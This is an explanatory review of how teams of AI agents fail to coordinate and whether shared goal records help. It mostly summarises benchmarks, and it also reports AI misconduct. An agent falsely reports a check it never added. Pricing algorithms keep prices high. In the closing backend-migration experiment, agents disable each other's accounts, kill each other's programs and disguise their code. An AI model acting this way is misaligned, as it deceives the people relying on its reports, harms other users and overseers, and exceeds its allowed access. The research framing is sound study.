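# Coordination failures in multi-agent AI systems and whether shared explicit goal structures reduce them

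## What are coordination failures, and what is a shared goal structure?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that act in the same environment, each choosing its own actions. Even when every program does its own job properly, the system can produce bad results because two programs overwrite each other's files, or one changes something another relies on. These are coordination failures. One possible remedy is a shared goal structure, which is a common record of what the programs are trying to achieve and how their tasks depend on each other.

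The problem is practical because several coding products now let a main program launch helpers while it works. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three of them: Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Claude Code launched an average of about 134 helpers per task on the hard tasks of one benchmark.

### Agents

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it in companies' current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters little for questions of coordination, where an agent can be defined as a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. This is close to the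 general account in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026).

A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The agent receives a goal as text, plans, and acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language-model agents with the classic software agents of earlier decades, whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer wrote out explicitly. A language-model agent's behavior comes from its training and its prompt, so nobody can find its goal by inspecting the agent.

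Bădică and colleagues explain that a fact given to such an agent in a prompt affects only the current session and does not change the underlying model. The agent can therefore draw on only the information about other agents' work that is in its instructions, messages, files and stored notes, which may be very little.

### Dependencies

The study of coordination usually starts from the work of Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston. *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work* (Malone and Crowston, 1990) defined coordination as "the act of managing interdependencies between activities performed to achieve a goal". *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) shortened this to "managing dependencies between activities". If activities do not depend on each other, there is nothing to coordinate. Because the definition refers to dependencies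 between activities rather than people, it applies to programs as well as office staff, and even to a single worker with two jobs.

A dependency exists when one agent's action changes whether, when or how well another can act. Suppose three agents are changing an online shop's software at the same time. The shop's database has an orders table with a column called `total`, which holds each price in euros. Agent A has to change the schema (the definition of the tables and columns) so that `total` holds the price in whole cents, which avoids rounding errors. Agent B writes the interface through which the website reads orders. This interface fetches `total`, puts a euro sign in front and returns the text. Agent C writes the tests.

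All three jobs serve one larger goal, that customers see what they actually paid. Each is a sub-goal, a goal that an agent pursues because it serves a larger one. Malone and Crowston call breaking a larger goal into smaller ones goal decomposition. They add that people sometimes work in the opposite direction, when they notice that what they are already doing could, with small additions, achieve a new goal.

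Crowston, in *A Taxonomy Of Organizational Dependencies and Coordination Mechanisms*, derived the main kinds of dependency from a very simple model of a task. A task has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which hold once it is over. In this model two tasks can affect each other only through something that appears among the preconditions or effects of both, which leaves few possibilities:

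- One task needs another's output. B's interface reads the column that A defines. The output has to exist in time and reach the agent that needs it, and it also has to be usable when it gets there. Usability is easy to overlook: a column can have the right name and the wrong unit.
- Two tasks need one resource. If A and C both need the only test database, one of them waits or somebody sets up a second one. Malone and Crowston list ways to decide who goes first, among them order of arrival, priorities, budgets and bidding.
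- Two tasks duplicate each other. B and C might each write a function that formats prices. This is a waste, but also an opportunity if anybody notices. In the software company that Crowston studied, staff checked each reported bug against a database of known problems, so that nobody fixed the same bug twice.
- Two results must fit together. B's interface and C's tests both assume something about how a price looks as text, say "€19.99" or "19.99 EUR". Either is fine if both agents choose it. Crowston's own example is the interface between two software modules, which the engineers of both may have to negotiate.

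Competition for resources can end in deadlock, where every agent holds something that another needs and all of them wait forever. *DPBench* (2026) tests language models for this with a version of the dining philosophers puzzle, in which each philosopher must pick up two forks and shares both with neighbors. A task can also destroy what another task needs, which the planning literature calls "clobbering". Li and colleagues found a clear case in Claude Code. Two helpers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one kept working with the other's files without any sign that they had changed.

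In *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (1995), Decker and Lesser adopted Malone and Crowston's definition, under which a coordination problem arises when the choice, order or timing of actions affects how well things turn out. They noted that the problem is harder when each agent has only a partial view of the tasks its actions belong to.

### How three agents can succeed and the product fail

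In the shop example, agent A's change converts every stored price correctly, so 19.99 becomes 1999. Agent B has been working in its own copy of the code from before the change, where the interface correctly returns "€19.99". Agent C tests the interface against a small stand-in database that it filled by hand, with a `total` of 19.99, and the tests pass. Because the three agents edited different files, the version-control system merges their work without reporting a conflict.

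The shop now shows a customer who paid €19.99 an order total of €1999. The tests still pass because their stand-in database still stores prices in euros.

Each agent did what its assignment asked, and a more skilled agent in its place might have done the same. A coordination failure differs from ordinary incompetence because the bad result comes from how the agents' actions fit together, not from any agent's inability to do its own task.

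Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They take two patches (sets of edits to a program) that different agents wrote without seeing each other's work. They run the same tests on each patch alone and then on the two together. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and $F_{AB}$ is the set that fails with both, the number of failures due to the combination is

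$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$$

that is, the tests that fail with both patches in place and with neither patch alone. The count is only as good as the tests. For the shop it would be zero, since agent C's tests miss the error, and Xia and colleagues themselves warn that the measure depends on what the tests cover.

Their example is similar to the shop. One agent adds a cache, which stores recent prices to avoid looking them up in the database, and makes the existing update function clear the old entry whenever a price changes. Another agent, which has not seen the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes directly to the database. Each patch works alone, but together they return a price of 100 after the true price has fallen to 80, because the first patch created a rule that every update must clear the cache, and the second agent had no way of learning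 it.

Something similar happens with real products, though nobody has a good estimate of how often. In the study by Li and colleagues, Kimi Code rebuilt a Python package for file handling. One helper wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the helper that wrote the tests expected text such as "755". Neither choice was wrong, but this and similar mismatches caused nine failures in the first test of the combined program, and the main agent had to reconcile the two sides.

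### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The shop's agents fail even though they serve the same owner, while other groups of agents fail because they serve different people. These two kinds of failure probably need different treatment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether cooperation is desirable and whether the agents' goals are the same.

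Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal, meaning that they rank all outcomes alike. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep to the left or all keep to the right, but if some do one and some the other, they can collide, which none of them wants. Two agents that each want to win a single prize do not share a goal in this sense, however similar their instructions look.

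In a conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if every assistant did it, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

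Agents collude when they cooperate in a setting where other people need them to compete. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. This is a failure for drivers, but the algorithms are already coordinating with each other, so a tool that improves coordination would not help prevent it.

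The distinction between miscoordination and conflict matters most for remedies that work by sharing information. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. If agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none has a reason to lie. Agents with different goals may have a reason to lie, and greater ability can then make outcomes worse.

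Even with a common goal, an agent has to know what to tell the others. Agent A could have sent a message about the change to cents, but nothing in its assignment indicated that the column's unit mattered to any other agent.

Conflict also makes it unclear who decides what counts as failure. Malone and Crowston observed that when two designers disagree about a product, an outsider can still judge their joint work by the quality of the final design, a standard the designers may not share.

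### Goal structures

A goal structure is a set of goals and sub-goals, together with the dependencies and priorities among them. In the shop, the top goal is to display prices correctly, and the three agents' jobs are sub-goals. The structure also includes the dependencies between those jobs, which are that B's interface reads A's column and C's tests must match B's output. It might also include a priority, such as that correct stored prices matter more than finishing the new interface today. A to-do list would contain the three jobs but not the links between them. More formal versions of a goal structure use task graphs and commitments from one agent to another, but the basic idea doesn't require either.

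Every team has a goal structure in this sense, even if no one has written it down. Proposals for improving coordination concern its form, and they tend to treat three properties as one, though they can occur separately.

A goal structure is explicit if it exists in a form that agents can read, check and refer to. The link between A's unit and B's euro sign was implicit, as was the rule about clearing the cache. A written plan is not necessarily visible to every agent. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent writes a script that sets out the stages of the work and their dependencies, while the helpers act on the instructions the main agent gives them.

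A goal structure is shared if all the agents have the same one. It can be shared without being explicit while the agents act, as when drivers follow the rule about which side of the road to use without consulting a document. Agents can also have the same information without using it. In one case from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, an agent told its partner that it had renamed a function and that the new version handled several files at once. The partner replied that it would continue with the version it could see. The merged program then passed a list of files to code written for a single file name, and crashed.

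A shared goal structure is negotiable if an affected agent can ask for a change and a stated procedure settles the request. Agents can share a lot of information without being able to negotiate changes in this way. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) gave agents the same description of a simple grid world and let them exchange rankings of the goals they preferred. When two agents wanted the same goal, each separately named a winner. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

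*AECP* (2026), a communication protocol for coding agents, is closer to a record that can change as the work goes on. Agents declare the interfaces of their modules before they finish them, so that others can build on the declarations. When an interface changes, the system finds the agents that have registered a dependency on it and requires them to revisit the new version before they complete their tasks. If agent B had been registered as a reader of `total` and the declaration had included the unit, the change to cents would have reached B in time, though B would still have had to adapt its code.

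Being told about a change doesn't give B a say in it. Under a negotiable structure, B could ask A to keep the old column for another week, or to put the cents in a new column with a different name. There are other ways to handle such a dependency, and some may take less effort than negotiation. For a designer and a manufacturer, Malone and Crowston listed three: the designer hands over the finished design, one side learns enough about the other's constraints to allow for them, or a common superior decides.

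The idea of a common record is about as old as the definition of coordination. In 1994 Malone and Crowston imagined a computer system that would show everyone on a project the status of all the other activities and their dependencies. Everyone could then see which tasks were late, and managers might have less need to use their authority.

The present proposal applies this to AI agents. Agents that work side by side should have one written record of their goals, sub-goals, dependencies and priorities that they can all read. Any agent affected by a goal or planned change should be able to request a revision, under rules known to all in advance. The question is how many coordination failures come from missing information, which such a record could supply, and how many come from agents that break their agreements or whose goals cannot all be met.

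## How do agents fail when they share one goal?

Agents that share one goal have no conflicts of interest, so something else must cause their teams' failures. Some researchers read the logs of failed runs and classify what went wrong. Others compare how one agent and a team perform on the same job.

### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to classify failures. The researchers collected 1,642 traces (complete logs of a run) from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). One framework, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. Experts developed the categories by reading 150 traces, and a language model then applied them to the larger collection. Human annotators who independently labeled 15 traces had a high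 level of agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement), though 15 traces is a small sample.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. About 44% of the failures are problems of system design, such as agents that repeat steps or don't know when to stop. Another 24% are problems of verification, such as approving a program that doesn't work. The remaining 32% fall under "inter-agent misalignment", which has six modes. From most to least common, with their shares of all recorded failures, they are:

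- Reasoning-action mismatch (13.2%). An agent reasons its way to one action and then takes a different one.
- Task derailment (7.4%). An agent drifts away from the task and does something irrelevant.
- Failure to ask for clarification (6.8%). An agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead without asking.
- Conversation reset (2.2%). An agent restarts the dialogue for no good reason, and the team loses its progress.
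- Ignored input (1.9%). An agent disregards what another has told it or recommended.
- Information withholding (0.85%). An agent has information that would affect another's decision and doesn't pass it on.

These failures can combine. In one trace, an agent learned the required format for login names but didn't tell the agent supervising it, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed logins, the supervisor gave up.

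Failing to ask, withholding information and resetting the conversation are information problems, and together they account for about 10 of the 32 percentage points. Mismatch and derailment, in which an agent doesn't follow its own reasoning or its assignment, account for another 21. All six modes can occur even when the agents share a goal.

The term "inter-agent misalignment" can suggest that the agents' goals conflict. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making business systems more reliable, summarizes the category as "communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives, and coordination failures".

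The systems behind MAST were unlikely to show conflicting objectives, because their agents all worked on one user's task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those agents also shared a coordinator and a workspace, and it adds failure modes that arise only when agents hold private information or serve different principals (the people on whose behalf they act). *ToMAS* (2026) interprets MAST's inter-agent misalignment category as failure to track other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. This fits the category better than conflicting objectives do, but it doesn't fit the most common mode, because an agent can act against its own reasoning with no other agent present.

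Someone who mistakenly believes that a third of failures come from conflicting goals will look for ways to negotiate priorities, but these teams had more need of agents that ask questions and finish what they start.

The percentages are out of date because Cemri and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, all several generations behind current ones. The categories still seem usable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to diagnostic investigations by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. An agent approved a wrong result in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

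### Two coding agents against one

*CooperBench* compares agents working together with a single agent doing the same tasks. A classification of failures can't show how much worse agents do when they work together, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, and each task consists of two features to add to the same program. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers confirmed that they are compatible by writing joint solutions that pass all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other will often make conflicting changes.

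In the solo condition, one agent implements both features. In the cooperative condition, two agents each implement one feature in separate copies of the program. Neither can see the other's assignment or code, but they can send messages at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences. They run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

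| Model | Solo successes | Successes with two agents | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Over all five models, successes fell from 1,039 with one agent to 558 with two agents doing the same work, a loss of 46%. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, and weighting each difficulty level equally gives 41%.

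Letting the agents send each other messages did not raise their final success rates. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs did slightly worse with messages (25.9%) than without (27.3%). Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Messages did help them avoid conflicting edits to the code. With an ordinary merge and no repairs, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But this advantage disappeared after the researchers' merge tools repaired many of the conflicts.

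One pair of agents was extending a function that groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. One agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged 10 messages with more than 3,000 words, nearly all about files and line numbers. They never confirmed with each other what the first option's default should be, and they made inconsistent choices. As with the unit of `total` in the shop example, both agents can know exactly who edits which lines and still disagree about what the code does.

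The researchers read 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and assigned each a cause. They attributed 26% of the failures to communication, meaning unanswered questions or messages that didn't convey what the partner needed. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer. Both continued on assumptions that might not match.

Another 32% were failures of commitment. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the claim and could not verify it because the two agents worked in separate copies of the code.

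The largest share, 42%, were failures of expectation, in which one agent clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner replied with the exact place where the code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though that code would not be there. The researchers suggest that training may contribute, because models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, but an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims. They did not test this hypothesis.

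These percentages stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so they are rough. Assigning failures to categories also requires judgment, because an agent that breaks a promise may have forgotten it, misunderstood it or lost the code in the merge.

Adding agents lowered the success rate on 46 tasks from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each additional agent brought its own feature, some of this decline is expected, since more features have to work at once. But if every feature were equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, well above the actual results. The decline was smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning for agents with simulated bodies, where average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

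### Newer runs of the benchmark

The models in the original coding tests are now more than a year old, and later results are mixed. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published runs in which one agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two agents sharing a repository in Git, a system for tracking and merging versions of code, succeeded on 51%. This gap of five percentage points is much smaller than the roughly 20 points that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost in the original tests. The shared repository may explain part of the improvement, because it lets agents inspect each other's work instead of relying on descriptions.

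*Relic* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26 and a pair on 13, so working in pairs again halved the number of successes. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models have solved the problem. *Relic* also excluded tasks that it considered broken, which left 469 in its full comparison. Broken tasks may therefore have caused some of the failures in earlier runs, for both single agents and pairs.

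In both sources, more organized teams did slightly better than a single agent. But the team setups changed several things at once, so the scores alone don't show whether a shared plan was responsible.

### The cost of splitting a problem

In the coding tasks it is hard to separate the difficulty of coordinating from the difficulty of making two features fit together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, separated them with puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, questions about family trees and scheduling problems, and tested 11 models from seven providers. In the paired condition, two copies of a model each received a partial view of the puzzle. Neither view was enough to solve it, but together they contained everything. The cost of collaboration for model $M$ on task $T$ is

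$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T)$$

where each $s$ is an average score between 0 and 1 over 50 runs. On average, pairs lost 28% of the solo score. They lost 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on questions about relations and 15% on puzzles with constraints, such as schedules. The weakest models lost about half their solo score and stronger ones less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro even did better than one agent.

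As a control, one agent received both partial views, in the same form as the pair, and had to combine them alone. On the spatial puzzles, a single agent averaged 0.75 with the complete puzzle and 0.70 with the two partial views, while a pair averaged 0.43. Combining the views therefore lowered a single agent's score only slightly, and most of the pair's loss came from having to do it in conversation. Sun and colleagues attribute between 80% and 86% of the loss to coordination, depending on the type of puzzle.

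They then looked for steps that successful pairs took and failed pairs often left out. They call the earliest step grounding, meaning that every claim can be traced to something an agent saw or was told. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent mixed up rows and columns when listing the walls on its own map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the two planned a route around walls that weren't there.

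Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents each had six clues to a logic puzzle. They took turns announcing clues for seven messages without asking for any, and got one of 12 entries right.

Integration means writing down both sides' facts and what follows from them before proposing an answer. A pair of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on the first move and then ended the conversation without combining their maps.

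Re-derivation means the partner works through a proposed answer before accepting it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square and proposed a route through that square. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to notice the contradiction.

Two thirds of the failed runs lacked at least two of these steps, but 13% lacked none, so missing steps don't explain every failure. Still, the steps do contribute to success. When the researchers added an instruction for each step to the agents' prompts, pairs recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The instructions told agents to cite the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question early on, state the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before accepting it. The average conversation fell from 18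 turns to 16, though the messages got longer.

The researchers also removed one instruction at a time. Pairs recovered only 10% of the loss without the instruction to recompute, but still recovered 36% without the instruction to write down the combined facts, even though integration had been the best single predictor of how much a pair lost. A statement of the combined facts is a small shared record, and in these puzzles writing one seems to have mattered less than having a partner who checked the answer. However, an agent that recomputes an answer may have to combine the facts anyway, which would make the separate instruction redundant. Two-agent puzzles also differ greatly from a software project that runs for weeks.

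### Groups that have the facts and don't use them

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar lack of checking when groups debate a question over several rounds. They ran open-weight models on 7,300 questions and problems in areas including medicine, finance and coding, and classified the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. In 94.9% of these, agents failed to recover from an error, for instance by ignoring a correction. In 83.4%, the group's decision process was flawed, for instance because agents agreed too early.

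Such numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison to successful debates. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed prematurely in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Part of this difference is almost true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes. Still, the equal rate of reasoning errors suggests that these groups failed mainly because they handled mistakes badly.

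Changing how the groups were organized had little effect. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, a hierarchy made answers more stable but did not reduce failures, and groups of seven did not fail significantly less often than groups of three. But access to documents, which can supply facts the whole group lacks, cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

A group of agents sometimes gets the answer wrong even though one member has the decisive fact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all know favor the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents know favor the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time,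 and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic also tested much larger teams on a task with many dependencies. It told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy browser game, and let each swarm run for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. Another specified which kinds of team to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and testers. A third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

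The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves, and they ran at a speed unsuited to humans. Anthropic partly attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so the games' quality is a weak measure of coordination. The company also measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the agents merged, and how much of each agent's files other agents had written.

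The models differed a lot on these measures. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its pull requests while also doing substantial work on shared files.

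The agents in the shop example worked in separate files, a sensible way to avoid clashes that human programmers also use, but the shop still displayed the wrong price. A high merge rate can hide such failures, and Anthropic's two measures would not detect them.

The result for prompts is some evidence that added structure doesn't always improve coordination. Assigning roles and a chief executive settles who does what and who decides, but doesn't by itself show an agent which other tasks depend on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a record of goals and dependencies would help.

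Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". This tendency helps when agents need a common convention, such as how to write a price, but when they need to divide up work, many will start on the same task unless they have some way to claim it.

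Large swarms do better when their tasks are independent. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, coordinate through a forum and review each other's findings. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws. It used about as much computation per flaw as agents that worked separately, in the parts of the code that both searched. One agent's missed flaw did not spoil another's work, whereas the game-building agents' changes affected one another.

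### Which failures could a shared record reach?

The failures in these studies come mainly from missing information, broken commitments and wrong expectations about partners. A shared record of goals and dependencies would probably help with each to a different degree.

Missing information is the easiest case. If the agent that knew the format of the login name had entered it as a requirement of the task, its supervisor could have read it there. But someone has to realize that a fact belongs in the record. The two agents with the grouping function wrote 3,000 words without settling the default value, and they might have written an equally long plan that also omitted it. A record could reduce this risk by requiring entries such as units, formats and defaults for every shared interface. In the original coding study, only 26% of the failures were communication problems. Some of those were unanswered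 questions, which a record would fix only if its rules required someone to reply.

A record can show who promised what, but it can't make an agent keep its promise. The agent that falsely reported a finished check would have marked it as finished in the record too, which might have spread the error to more agents. A record would be more useful if agents had to provide evidence, such as a passing test or a link to the code, before marking a commitment as complete. The same applies to agents that reason correctly and then do something else, the most common form of inter-agent misalignment in MAST. Another agent or a test has to compare the result with the promise.

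Wrong expectations are the hardest failures for a shared record to fix, and they were the largest group in the coding study, at 42%. By definition, the agent had already received the relevant information and acted as though it hadn't. Putting the same information in one more document may not change that. A record could still help if it brought the information back when the agent needed it, or if it kept the agent from finishing until the agent had dealt with the dependency. *AECP*, the protocol that makes agents revisit a changed interface before they complete their tasks, works roughly like this. Much of the benefit would then come from the rule that stops the agent, and less from writing the goals down.

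## What happens when agents' goals conflict?

Telling agents about each other's goals can fix a coordination failure only if the agents then want to act differently. Two small games illustrate this. In both, agents A and B choose at the same time, and each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff is a number that measures how well the result meets that agent's own goal.

### When an announcement is enough

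Suppose agents A and B are each writing one part of a program, and each has to choose a version of a library (ready-made code that both parts use). The versions are equally good, but the parts work together only if they use the same version.

| | B picks version 1 | B picks version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks version 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A picks version 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the agents choose without talking, they may well end up with nothing. If A announces that it will use version 1, B's best choice is also version 1, and A then has no reason to switch. Writing this choice in a shared record would work equally well.

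Agents with the same goal can fail badly when they don't announce what they will do. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialized pair failed in 31. Both models in the pair were trying to let the vehicle through, but neither could tell the other which side it would choose.

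### When knowing each other's goals changes nothing

Now suppose A and B work for different users on the same computing cluster. Each can be restrained and run only the jobs it needs, or be greedy and start extra jobs in case they prove useful. The more jobs there are, the slower the cluster gets. Agents that share a budget or a calendar can face the same problem.

| | B is restrained | B is greedy |
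|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is greedy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is restrained, A gets 4 by being greedy and 3 by being restrained. If B is greedy, A gets 2 by being greedy and 1 by being restrained. Greed is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both agents can know the whole table, including what the other wants, and still make the same choices. Announcements don't help. If A promises restraint and B believes it, B does best by being greedy, and A would do better by breaking the promise. A shared record of both agents' goals wouldn't solve this problem, even though it would describe it accurately.

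A penalty for greed can change the agents' choices. Suppose the cluster deducts $f$ points from a greedy agent's payoff. Restraint is then better for A whatever B does if $3 > 4 - f$ and $1 > 2 - f$, both of which hold when $f > 1$. A strict limit on each agent's jobs would also work, because it removes the greedy option. Someone still has to measure how much each agent uses, and a shared record could help with that, but only the penalty or the limit changes the agents' behavior.

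Meeting again can also give agents a reason for restraint. Suppose that after each round the agents play another with probability $\delta$, and that each stays restrained until the other is greedy, then is greedy forever. An agent that is greedy now gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, so restraint pays at least as well if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. The agents must be able to see what the other did, and they must expect to meet again. Even then, two agents that each expect the other to be greedy will both be greedy.

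*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games of this kind, including the compute table with one point subtracted from every payoff. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. Without additional rules, the newer models almost always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games.

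The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. The percentages below show the models' payoffs, averaged over all models and games, on a scale from 0% (every agent acts selfishly) to 100% (every agent cooperates).

| Arrangement | How it works | Gain from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation with longer histories | Partners change; agents also see how a partner's earlier partners behaved | 23% |
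| Reputation | Partners change; agents see a partner's recent games | 32% |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them, by a plan they know in advance | 70% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

Contracts and mediation worked best, and both rely on an outside system to carry out what the agents agreed to. Reputation, which gives agents information about strangers, worked much less well, and longer histories seem to have made it worse. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most, cooperation became nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without any such arrangement, this switching made the results worse.

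The results suggest that current models understand the incentives well enough to respond when the rules change. They don't show how selfish agents are in ordinary use, because these models had instructions to care only about their own points.

Repeated interaction can also make outcomes worse if agents retaliate. In games where agents share a resource, when one agent takes too much, the others often respond by taking more too. Hammond and colleagues describe one such game, GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which agents manage a shared lake, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

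### Three agents migrate one backend

Retaliation was also common in an experiment where agents received contradictory instructions. The experiment is from Anthropic's August 2026 study, which also describes the game-building swarms. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine held a Python backend (the server-side part of an application). One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. There were 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

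All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code. Anthropic divided the outcomes into four types:

- Force: one agent settles the conflict by taking away the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refuse to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agree to a resolution, for example by standing down.
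- Unsettled: the agents reach none of these outcomes.

Episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled their conflicts within two hours.

Mythos 5 agents weren't always peaceful, despite the 98% figure. In some episodes with both Mythos models, an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

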